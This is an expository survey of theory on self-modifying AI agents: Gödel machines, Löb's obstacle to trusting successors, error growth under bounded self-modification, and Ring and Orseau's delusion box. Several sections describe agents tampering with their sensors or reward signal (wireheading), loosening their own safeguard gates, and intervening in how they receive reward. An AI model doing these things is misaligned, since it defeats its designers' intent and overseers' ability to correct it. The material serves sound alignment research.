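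Finally, the agent optimises perfectly, comparing all named policies over an infinite future without error. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's power to modify itself by allowing any change at any time, and argue that this also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so. Their argument does not extend to an agent that chooses among changes imperfectly, for which a small error in judging a successor could matter at every later step.

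## Self-modification with limited computation

An ideal agent gains nothing by becoming smarter, because it already chooses perfectly. However, if an agent with a slow computer and a mediocre algorithm spends an hour making its search routine twice as fast, everything it does afterwards benefits. These limits give it a reason to rewrite itself, but they also make it worse at telling good rewrites from bad ones.

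### The Gödel machine

The most cautious rule is to demand a proof before every change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that follows this rule on a real computer with a lifetime of $T$ steps. Its utility at time $t$ is the reward it expects to collect before the end:

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r_\tau\Big]$$

The clock keeps running while the machine thinks, so utility already includes the cost of computation.

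The initial program $p$ has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the environment, using any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for improvements to $p$. The programmer also supplies axioms describing how the hardware executes each instruction, the resources it uses, what is known about the environment, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory, including $p$. A program can contain its own description without a vicious circle, since programs that print their own source code exist.

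The machine then works as follows.

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what a part of the memory currently contains. No invalid step can get in.
2. The proof-writing program also proposes a piece of code, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite $p$.
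3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a time $t_1$ has higher utility than leaving $p$ to continue its search:
$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at } t_1)$$
4. If $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite all of $p$, the proof searcher included.

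The theorem refers to a moment slightly in the future because checking takes time, and a rewrite that was useful a million steps ago may be useless now.

The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a prior probability $P(w)$ for each program $w$. In phase $i$, it runs every program with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for $2^i P(w)$ steps, so more probable programs get more time. If program $w$ can write the required proof in $f$ steps, the searcher finds it within a constant multiple of $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity, because the factor $1/P(w)$ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The factor can still be very large, about $10^{30}$ for a program of 100 random bits. The machine may replace this searcher with a better one, but it must use the current searcher to find the proof that justifies the replacement.

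### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal. The result depends on the target theorem, which compares switching now with continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the machine would earn 50 if it never changed, and it finds a rewrite that would earn 60. A greedy machine would switch. But if the searcher is likely to find a much better rewrite soon, so that continuing to search is worth 70, the target theorem for the first rewrite would be that 60 is greater than 70, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the better rewrite is so hard to find that continuing is worth only 55, the theorem is true and switching now is right.

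So "globally optimal" means better than waiting for whatever else this searcher would find in the time left. The machine may miss a far better program because its searcher would never reach it. The machine does not have to calculate either side of the inequality exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more steps than the few needed to install the faster version, whatever the total reward turns out to be.

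Schmidhuber assumes for this theorem that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is enough when the axioms could refute the target theorem if it were false, as with a finite calculation. In general, the axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms can prove false statements. A machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and would then carry it out.

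There are also good rewrites that the machine will never make. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with effectively listed axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the claim that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Even if an improvement is provable, the machine cannot make it when the proof is too long for the time available. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. However, programmers routinely adopt improvements that they have tested but never proved.

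Schmidhuber's own example of an easy case starts with AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. This agent needs a very long set-up phase before it acts. In a world where pressing a lever always pays, a short proof could show that it is better to abandon the set-up and start pressing. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he wrote that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine for harder worlds, and that building one would probably require carefully choosing the axioms and the first proof searcher.

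### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Most useful rewrites will leave the machine able to rewrite itself again. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later changes that the current rewrite leads to. This demands a lot of the proof, which must show that the new program will make good changes when it acts on proofs of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

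Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box_T\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

A system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable in this system, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves, although one would expect it to do so for every $\varphi$.

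The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$, and add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. This is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's result, must be inconsistent. Since $T$ and "$\varphi$ is false" together lead to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

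Now take an agent that performs an action only if $T$ proves that the action leads to its goal $G$. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. The agent cannot list the successor's future actions, just as the programmers of a strong chess program cannot list its future moves. It needs a general argument:

- The successor will perform an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$.
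- Whatever $T$ proves is true.
- So whatever the successor does will lead to $G$.

The agent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code, but Löb's theorem blocks the second. For a particular action $b$, the agent can prove "if $T$ proves that $b$ leads to $G$, then $b$ leads to $G$" only if it can already prove that $b$ leads to $G$. It would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which would leave it no use for a successor. The agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

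Everitt and colleagues' ideal agents do not face this obstacle, because they directly compute what each possible successor would do after every history. An agent needs to trust its successor in general only when it cannot compute the successor's actions itself.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair uses a sequence of systems that starts with $T_0$, where each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the axioms that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_{100}$ can then approve a successor that reasons in $T_{99}$. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because no system has to prove its own soundness. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than its predecessor, even though the rewrite was meant to make the agent more capable. After 100 rewrites the agent reasons in $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor.

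Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also presents parametric polymorphism, which represents the position on the ladder with a symbol. Roughly, the system contains a constant $\kappa$ that stands for an unspecified whole number, and axioms stating that if $\kappa$ is above zero, whatever the system proves is true once $\kappa - 1$ replaces $\kappa$. Parent and successor can now use the same system, but the number still falls by one each time a parent trusts its successor. Because $\kappa$ is finite, the agent's approval covers only a finite but unknown number of generations and gives no guarantee for goals that must hold forever.

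A system that escaped these restrictions could be worse than one that obeyed them. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an agent that has to press a button once, at any time. Today the agent proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. The successor trusts its own successor in the same way and also doesn't press it. Each generation can prove that someone will press the button, but nobody ever does. This is the procrastination paradox, and it means that an agent's trust in its successors can't depend on an endless chain of further successors.

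Agents can also avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem by reasoning with probabilities instead of requiring proof, an observation that *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits to Stuart Armstrong. An agent that maximises expected utility can build a successor because the successor will probably choose well, without first proving that its reasoning is infallible. Armstrong gave no positive result, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it made any observations.

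The drawback of this approach is that the agent accepts some risk at every step. If each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that 100 successive rewrites introduce none is only 37%.

### When small errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much an imperfect agent can lose in the worst case. They use Everitt and colleagues' model of policy modification, in which each action includes a choice of the next policy, and add four kinds of imperfection. The agent may choose actions whose expected discounted utility is up to $\varepsilon$ below the best available. Its utility function may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step. Its probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. It may also be too impatient, with a discount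 factor $\gamma$ below the correct value $\gamma^*$.

The loss in the table is the utility that the agent could still obtain from step $t$ onwards but will not, with discounting starting at step $t$. The examples use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the most utility an agent can obtain is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss at step $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | $\min\!\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at step 1; 1.03 at step 45; all 10 from step 67 |
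| Wrong utility function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong probabilities | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 at every step |
| Impatience | about $(2\gamma^{*k}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, where $\gamma^k = 1/2$ | with $\gamma^* = 0.99$, about 87 out of 100 at every step |

Only the loss from imperfect choice grows with time, and it grows exponentially. Let $\delta$ be the average loss at step $t$. Discounted to the first step, this loss is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice was within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \leq \varepsilon$, and therefore $\delta \leq \varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the loss is zero at every step, which is Everitt and colleagues' theorem for perfectly rational agents.

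Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their example, one action always gives a utility of 1 and the other 0, and each policy in a long chain installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies take the good action, and every later one takes the bad action. Discounted to step 1, the utility lost from step 67 onward is less than 0.01, so the initial policy is within its permitted error. But from step 67 onward, the agent gets none of the utility still available.

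The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. An agent with the same numbers could install a successor that fails completely after an observation that has probability 0.001. The agent tolerates this because the expected loss is 0.009, but if the observation occurs, it loses nearly everything at step 2.

With the other three imperfections, by contrast, the mistake stays the same size, because the agent optimises perfectly for its slightly wrong beliefs or values and will not install a successor that does worse by those standards. The constant loss can still be large. For example, an impatient agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would rather have a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards than wait seven steps for a reward of 1 at every step forever.

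The exponential result is easy to overstate because Tětek and colleagues hold the two agents they compare to different standards. The ordinary agent stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice in every situation it could get into, while the self-modifying agent has to do so only once, at the start. If a programmer wrote the whole chain into one fixed policy, that policy would also fail at step 67. Self-modification causes the harm by letting an agent discard the decision procedure that would have kept its later errors small. A worst-case bound cannot show how often a realistic agent would do this.

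The loss also matters only to someone who cares about step 67 more than the agent does at step 1. Tětek and colleagues think such a difference will be common, since designers may add discounting merely to make long-term planning tractable. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the guarantee lasts more than 900 steps. Tětek and colleagues suspect that telling the agent its error rate would not necessarily help, because its reasoning about that rate would be subject to the same error.

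### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

A limited agent may also judge its rewrites by test results. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when such an agent can still learn from data. Their agent makes any change that it can prove will raise its utility immediately. This rule is greedier than the Gödel machine's, which compares a rewrite with everything the search might find later. If the utility is accuracy on a finite set of examples, for instance, the agent can often raise it by giving itself a more flexible set of predictors, which then fit the examples by accident.

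The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Rules that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label a lower point "yes" and a higher one "no". Rules that answer by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d+1$. A class is learnable in the distribution-free sense if some number of random examples, fixed in advance, is enough to find a nearly best predictor in it with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. This holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, which is a classical result of learning theory.

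Wang and colleagues apply this to an agent that can change its own class of predictors. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all predictors in all the classes that the agent's decision rule could lead it to adopt. Distribution-free learnability survives if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \leq K \quad \text{for some finite } K$$

An earlier version of the paper required only that the VC dimension of each class separately stay below a common bound, which is not enough. A class with a single predictor has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move among infinitely many such classes may be able to reach a predictor for every possible labelling. The later version, retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this by bounding the VC dimension of the union of the classes.

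Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can destroy its own learnability by following its utility function. If the agent can always find a change that raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without fitting the current examples any worse, and if its utility includes a bonus for flexibility, it will keep making such changes indefinitely. The proof relies heavily on this bonus, which few designers would add deliberately. Without the bonus, the theorem still identifies the boundary but does not show that the agent will cross it.

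Other kinds of self-modification matter mainly through their effect on $\mathcal{G}$. A new architecture matters only through the predictors it makes available, and no change of training algorithm can make a class of infinite VC dimension learnable. Hardware is an exception, because an agent that moves itself to a machine with a fixed, finite number of memory states can lose the ability to learn even the simple threshold rule over the whole numbers, since there are more thresholds than memory states.

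### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues' remedy accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The capacity gate requires the new class to lie inside a family of predictors that the designer fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$ for $m$ training examples. The validation gate requires the error on separate validation data to fall by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin. With high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error.

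If $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, each change must lower the measured error by at least 0.05. The old and new measurements can each be off by up to 0.02, so the true error falls by at least 0.01. An agent that starts with an error of 0.30, in a family whose best predictor has an error of 0.10, can therefore make at most 20 changes. With high probability, its last predictor is within order $\sqrt{K(m)/m}$ of the best one in the class where it stops, ignoring logarithmic factors. There may be a better class that the agent never adopted.

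The earlier version of the paper, unlike the later one, tested the rule in numerical experiments. When agents could change their class of predictors, the two-gate agent accepted a few early changes and then stopped, at a lower test error than the agents with "destructive" policies, which kept changing their classes and did worse on new data as complexity increased. This is ordinary overfitting. It illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often practical systems would overfit in this way.

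The guarantees assume independent examples from one unchanging distribution, but an agent that acts on its environment changes the data it receives. An agent can also still learn without distribution-free learnability. The class of all computable predictors has infinite VC dimension, yet Solomonoff's predictor converges on any computable distribution, with a total error that depends on the complexity of that distribution. An agent with unlimited flexibility loses the guarantee that some fixed number of examples will be enough for every target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very flexible models often generalise well in practice, and present the cap as necessary for a worst-case guarantee.

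*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction of AI systems. Human feedback is also a finite set of examples, so an agent that increases its flexibility without limit may fit all the corrections it receives and still fail to generalise from them.

The two-gate rule protects an agent only while the gates stay in place, and the agent has a reason to loosen them if doing so would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have solved the regress that the last option creates. If the new gate in turn approved changes based on proofs in the same formal system, Löb's theorem would again be an obstacle.

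## Agents that can falsify their own inputs

An agent can defeat its designer's purpose without changing its code or utility function. Its utility depends on what it observes, so an agent that controls its own sensors can make them show whatever gives the highest utility. Ring and Orseau added this possibility to the standard model in 2011 with a device they called the delusion box.

In a milder kind of shortcut, the agent's sensors still work, but the designer has rewarded the wrong thing. For example, a designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot will soon discover that driving in circles earns the most reward. A delusion box lets the agent alter the reward signal before it arrives, so the designer can reward exactly the right thing and still fail.

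### How the box works

The world outside the agent has two parts in this model. The inner environment contains everything the designer cares about. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and can change each observation on the way. The agent's action is a pair $a = (d, \check a)$, where $\check a$ is the action in the inner environment and $d$ is a program for the box. If the inner environment puts out the observation $\check o$, the agent receives

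$$o = d(\check o)$$

At the start, $d$ leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can send a new program at every step. For a robot with a camera and a reward signal, one program might pass on the camera image and set the reward to 1. Another might discard everything and show a stored picture.

The inner environment cannot read $d$, so it behaves the same way whatever the box does to its output. Ring and Orseau assume this to stress how much control an agent is likely to have over its immediate surroundings. The box stands for any mechanism with the same effect, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to assign the existence of a box as high a probability as each argument requires.

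### When a reward-seeker switches to the box

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that a box exists, and let value be the average reward per step within the agent's horizon. If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the value is at least $p$, because the agent receives 1 at every step if the box exists and at least 0 otherwise.

If the agent leaves the box alone, the value is at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. Here $\bar r$ is the reward it expects to earn honestly, without the box, in a world that has one. The second term generously assumes that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world with no box. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

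$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent starts using the box no later than this point, and possibly much earlier. If $\bar r = 0$, for instance, the bound is 0.50, although an agent that earns nothing has nothing to lose by trying the box. The bound is this high only because of the generous assumption about worlds with no box. Suppose instead that honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, and that an agent that commits to a nonexistent box earns nothing. Committing is then worth $p$, so the threshold is $\bar r$.

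| Honest reward $\bar r$ | Ring and Orseau's bound on $p$ | Threshold if honest work earns $\bar r$ in either case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | any $p$ above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

In both columns, the more reward the agent gets from honest work, the more confident it must be that the box works before it switches. A designer can therefore delay the switch by rewarding honest work generously. But both thresholds stay below 1 unless honest work already earns the maximum reward, so an agent that becomes confident enough will still use the box.

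The cap on rewards matters here too. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, includes a grid world with a tile where an agent can alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. If ordinary squares gave a reward of at most 1 per step, a one in $10^{15}$ chance that the tile worked would give an expected reward of about 10 per step.

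Schmidhuber's Gödel machine offers no protection, as Ring and Orseau note, because a rewrite that uses the box can pass its proof test.

Six years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related argument without the box in a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005). He argued that AIXI would reshape everything within its reach to keep its reward channel at the maximum, with no regard for human lives or anything else. This prediction goes further than Ring and Orseau's result because Yudkowsky's AIXI has a reason to act on the world, which might otherwise cut off its rewards. In Ring and Orseau's model, nothing can interrupt the false rewards, so once the box reports 1, the agent has no reason to do anything in particular to the inner environment.

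The same post describes a self-improving version of AIXI that changes the meaning of "reward channel" from a button its users press to an internal counter. This is more like the hedonistic chess player changing its utility function than like an agent using a delusion box.

### Goals and predictions

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but its goal is a condition on its observations, and it can falsify those. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of steps it takes to reach the goal honestly. The agent's weights halve with every step, so programming the box to show the right string is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n}$. Honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

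$$p > 2^{\,n-l}$$

Suppose the goal is to see a cup of coffee on a desk. One picture is enough to satisfy it, so $n = 1$. If the agent needs 5 steps to make and deliver real coffee, it prefers the box once $p$ exceeds 1/16. If it needs 20 steps, a chance of about one in 500,000 is enough. The longer the real goal takes, the lower the $p$ at which the agent prefers the box, at least for an agent this impatient. If delivering real coffee takes no more steps than faking the picture, the bound is 1, so the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

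Ring and Orseau bound the number of errors the prediction-seeking agent can make. The agent always predicts the most probable observation, so when it is wrong, the observation that occurred had a probability of at most one half. Each error therefore rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program $q$ started with weight $\rho(q)$, the agent can make at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before only $q$'s weight is left.

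The true program belongs to the set of all programs that contain a delusion box. If the set has a total weight of 1/8 and the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, then by this count the agent needs about 3 errors to learn that some box exists, but up to 1,000 before it can predict the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will believe in the box long before it can predict the inner environment well. It will then program the box to produce a predictable sequence and stop making errors.

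### The agent that seeks surprise

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to refute as many programs as possible, but using a box that shows whatever the agent chooses refutes very few. The first time the agent asks for a blank screen and gets one, it can discard every program that has no box and would have shown something else. After that, every surviving program with a box predicts the blank screen, and the agent would learn nothing more by continuing to look at it.

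Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", though it may still use the box to experiment. Their statement applies only to the informed version of the agent.

The argument for them is that the box applies a function, which can merge two different observations into one but cannot split one into two. So apart from what the agent learns about the box itself, filtered observations never refute more programs than the unfiltered ones would have. The agent can still be no worse off, for example if the box swaps black and white in every image, or if the agent has nothing left to learn about the inner environment.

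*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the result may depend on the box being unable to generate random observations. If the agent could make the box toss fair coins, each toss would refute half of the surviving weight, which is the most a one-bit observation can refute on average. The agent might watch coin tosses forever, because its utility function does not distinguish noise from facts about the world.

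Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four agents with an interest in the inner environment itself. Hibbard objected in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas people will want to build agents for many purposes. An agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to do unrelated tasks, such as making coffee.

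### What each agent can still see

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only the reward in its observation. It can set the reward to 1 and leave the camera image unchanged, so it still receives accurate information about the world. This information is useless in the present model, because every action in the inner environment now leads to the same reward, but it becomes useful once the environment can destroy the agent.

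The other two agents that use the box generally have to replace their real observations with false ones. The goal-seeker can be blind to its environment only briefly, because its goal yields utility only once and it gains nothing more from the box after the $n$ false observations. The prediction-seeker stays blind for as long as it wants perfect scores, because an observation that it can predict with certainty contains no new information.

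Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement-learning agent differs from a human drug user because it keeps both its ability to reason and its contact with the world. They find the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker more like drug users, because both cut themselves off from the world.

Researchers also call this behaviour wireheading, after an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward center of the brain, and some neglected to eat. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, because they can raise their own observed reward, as the rats could. The other agents have no reward signal, so the box only extends the idea of wireheading to them.

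The delusion box, unlike an addictive drug, also leaves what an agent values unchanged. In explaining why a person might refuse methamphetamine, Hibbard expects that addiction would change the person's motives, so that health and family no longer mattered, and rejects this future on the basis of present motives. Such a drug combines false reward with a change of utility function, and an agent that would refuse the change might still accept the false reward.

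### Whether the agent believes anything false

In this model, a deluded agent need not hold a mistaken belief. The program it sends to the box is part of its action, so the program stays in the history. An agent that programs the box to report a reward of 1 correctly expects to observe 1.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the inner reward from the observed reward. The inner reward $\check r$ is, for example, the reward a chess judge gives for the true position. The observed reward is $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is the distortion in state $s$. If the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, an agent that has no idea which positions are winning may assign a probability of only 1/3 to an inner reward of 1, yet be certain that it will observe a reward of 1 if it alters its sensor. This correct prediction leads a reinforcement-learning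 agent to tamper with the sensor.

People do something similar when they watch a film. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that viewers know the film's false observations are make-believe and do not revise any beliefs about the real world.

Unlike the viewer, the agent computes utility from $o$ alone. Although $\rho$ contains the knowledge that $o$ is a fabrication, this knowledge doesn't affect the utility. "Delusion" in this literature therefore means that observations no longer carry the information the designer intended, whatever the agent believes. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world.

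Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine offers a person the most pleasant delusions possible but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement-learning agent would enter, but an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not. The comparison is imperfect because people in Nozick's machine do not know they are in it, whereas the delusion box erases nothing from the agent's memory.

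Even the blinded agents need not have any false beliefs. After a thousand steps of seeing only stored pictures, a prediction-seeker may know very little about the current state of the inner environment, but it can know that its information is out of date.

### How an agent would find out about the box

Ring and Orseau's arguments do not depend on AIXI's prior and work for any $\rho$, as long as $p$ becomes high enough. Hibbard says that the agent can bring $p$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, but this is true only if it explores the right thing.

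Adding a box in front of any inner environment does not change the observations that the program prints, as long as the box passes everything through unchanged. Every history is therefore consistent with both the program with the box and the program without it, or with neither, so their relative weight never changes. The agent might infer that a box exists from indirect evidence, such as a wiring diagram of its own camera, but only if its prior already connects such diagrams with cameras that it can tamper with.

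This weakens the prediction-seeker's argument most. Three errors made while the box is idle rule out both programs that include a box and their counterparts that don't, so the errors need not make a box more probable.

Ordinary experience cannot rule out a box either. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a similar point about the meaning of reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send an agent a large reward to show they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent therefore has an incentive to intervene in how it receives its reward.

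An agent with a long horizon does not need a high $p$ to try the box because, unlike in the Simpleton Gambit, it can test the box and go back to earning reward honestly if nothing happens. Suppose it counts the next 1,000 rewards equally and earns 0.9 per step honestly, with or without a box. If a one-step test succeeds, it collects 1,000 instead of 900. If the test fails, it loses at most 0.9. The test is therefore worth making once $p$ exceeds about 0.009, far below the 0.91 in Ring and Orseau's bound.

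The same reasoning also fixes the argument about the prediction-seeker. If it expects to make 100 errors in its next 1,000 forecasts, and a test can add at most one error, the test is worth making once $p$ exceeds about 0.01. This assumes that one test settles the question and does no lasting damage. Under those assumptions, this reasoning gives stronger support than Ring and Orseau's own arguments for the conclusion that these agents will use the box.

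### If the inner environment could read the program

Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot observe how the agent has programmed the box. Dropping this assumption alone would not deter the three agents that use the box. An inner environment that detected the tampering could send a reward of 0 or a picture of an empty desk, but the box would replace either before it reached the agent. To punish the agent, the environment would have to disable the box or damage the agent's code. For example, a human overseer who noticed the false rewards could disconnect the box.

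The knowledge-seeker's good behaviour is more fragile. Suppose the inner environment shows new, unpredictable images only while the box is blacking out half of each one, and otherwise repeats a single familiar image. Half of a new image rules out more programs than a whole familiar one, so the knowledge-seeker would keep using the box to black out half of what it sees.

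## Utility functions proposed to prevent self-deception

An agent uses the delusion box because its utility depends on observations that the box can fabricate. The proposed remedies leave the box in place and change what utility depends on. A knowledge-seeking agent values what its observations reveal about the environment. Hibbard's agent values the state of the world as its model describes it. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats reward as evidence about what it ought to value.

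### Knowledge without noise

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents the knowledge-seeker as fully autonomous because, unlike AIXI, it needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Orseau proved that, for a class of horizon functions, the knowledge-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its choices eventually become as good, by its own measure, as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI has no such guarantee. *AIXIjs* adds that knowledge is a less arbitrary goal than reward, although how much the agent learns from an observation still depends on its prior and on the environments it considers.

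However, the agent works only in deterministic environments. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and added that this could well be called self-delusion.

The problem with $-\rho(h)$ is that it rewards any improbable observation, as it does with a delusion box that tosses coins. Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins at each step. It knows that coin A is fair. Coin B is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so it lands heads with probability 3/4.

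Tossing coin A leaves half of the surviving weight, whichever side comes up. Tossing coin B leaves 3/4 of the weight after heads and 1/4 after tails, or $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.625$ on average. The 2011 agent minimizes the expected remaining weight, so it always tosses coin A and never finds out what coin B is. A later "entropy-seeking" version, which uses $-\log_2 \rho(h)$ as its utility, makes the same choice because coin A yields 1 bit per toss and coin B yields only 0.81 on average.

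Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, rewarded information gain instead. This is the drop in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, measured as entropy. Let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be the probability the agent gives to environment $\nu$ after history $h$. The expected gain from action $a$, in a form that *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) also uses, is

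$$\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h) \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha)\, \log_2 \frac{\nu(o \mid ha)}{\xi(o \mid ha)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one environment's prediction differs from that of the whole mixture. It is zero if every environment assigns the same probabilities.

Both environments in the example assign the same probability of heads to coin A, so tossing it provides no information about which environment is the true one. For coin B, the mixture predicts heads with probability 3/4. The "fair" environment contributes $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.75) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.21$ bits and the "two-headed" environment contributes $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.42$ bits, for an average of 0.31 bits.

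| | Coin A | Coin B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of weight left (2011 agent minimises this) | 0.50 | 0.625 | A |
| Expected information gain in bits (2013 agent maximises this) | 0 | 0.31 | B |

One tail proves that coin B is fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability that it is two-headed is 1024/1025, and another toss is worth almost nothing to the agent. The agent began with 1 bit of uncertainty and can't expect to gain more than that in total, whereas the entropy-seeker gains a bit from every toss of coin A.

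The repair works because the agent now counts "a fair coin" as one environment. The 2011 agent represented it as many deterministic programs, each containing a different list of results, so every toss refuted half of them. The newer agent therefore has no lasting incentive to use a delusion box that generates random pictures. Orseau and colleagues also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that a knowledge-seeker using a semimeasure may fail to seek knowledge, even in a deterministic environment, unless the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

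None of this makes the agent useful for anything else. If it is given two untested medicines and a queue of patients, it will find out how well each one works, but then it will have no reason to prescribe the better one. If it knows the cure rate of one medicine and is unsure about the other, it will keep prescribing the uncertain one as long as there is something left to learn, even if the results look poor.

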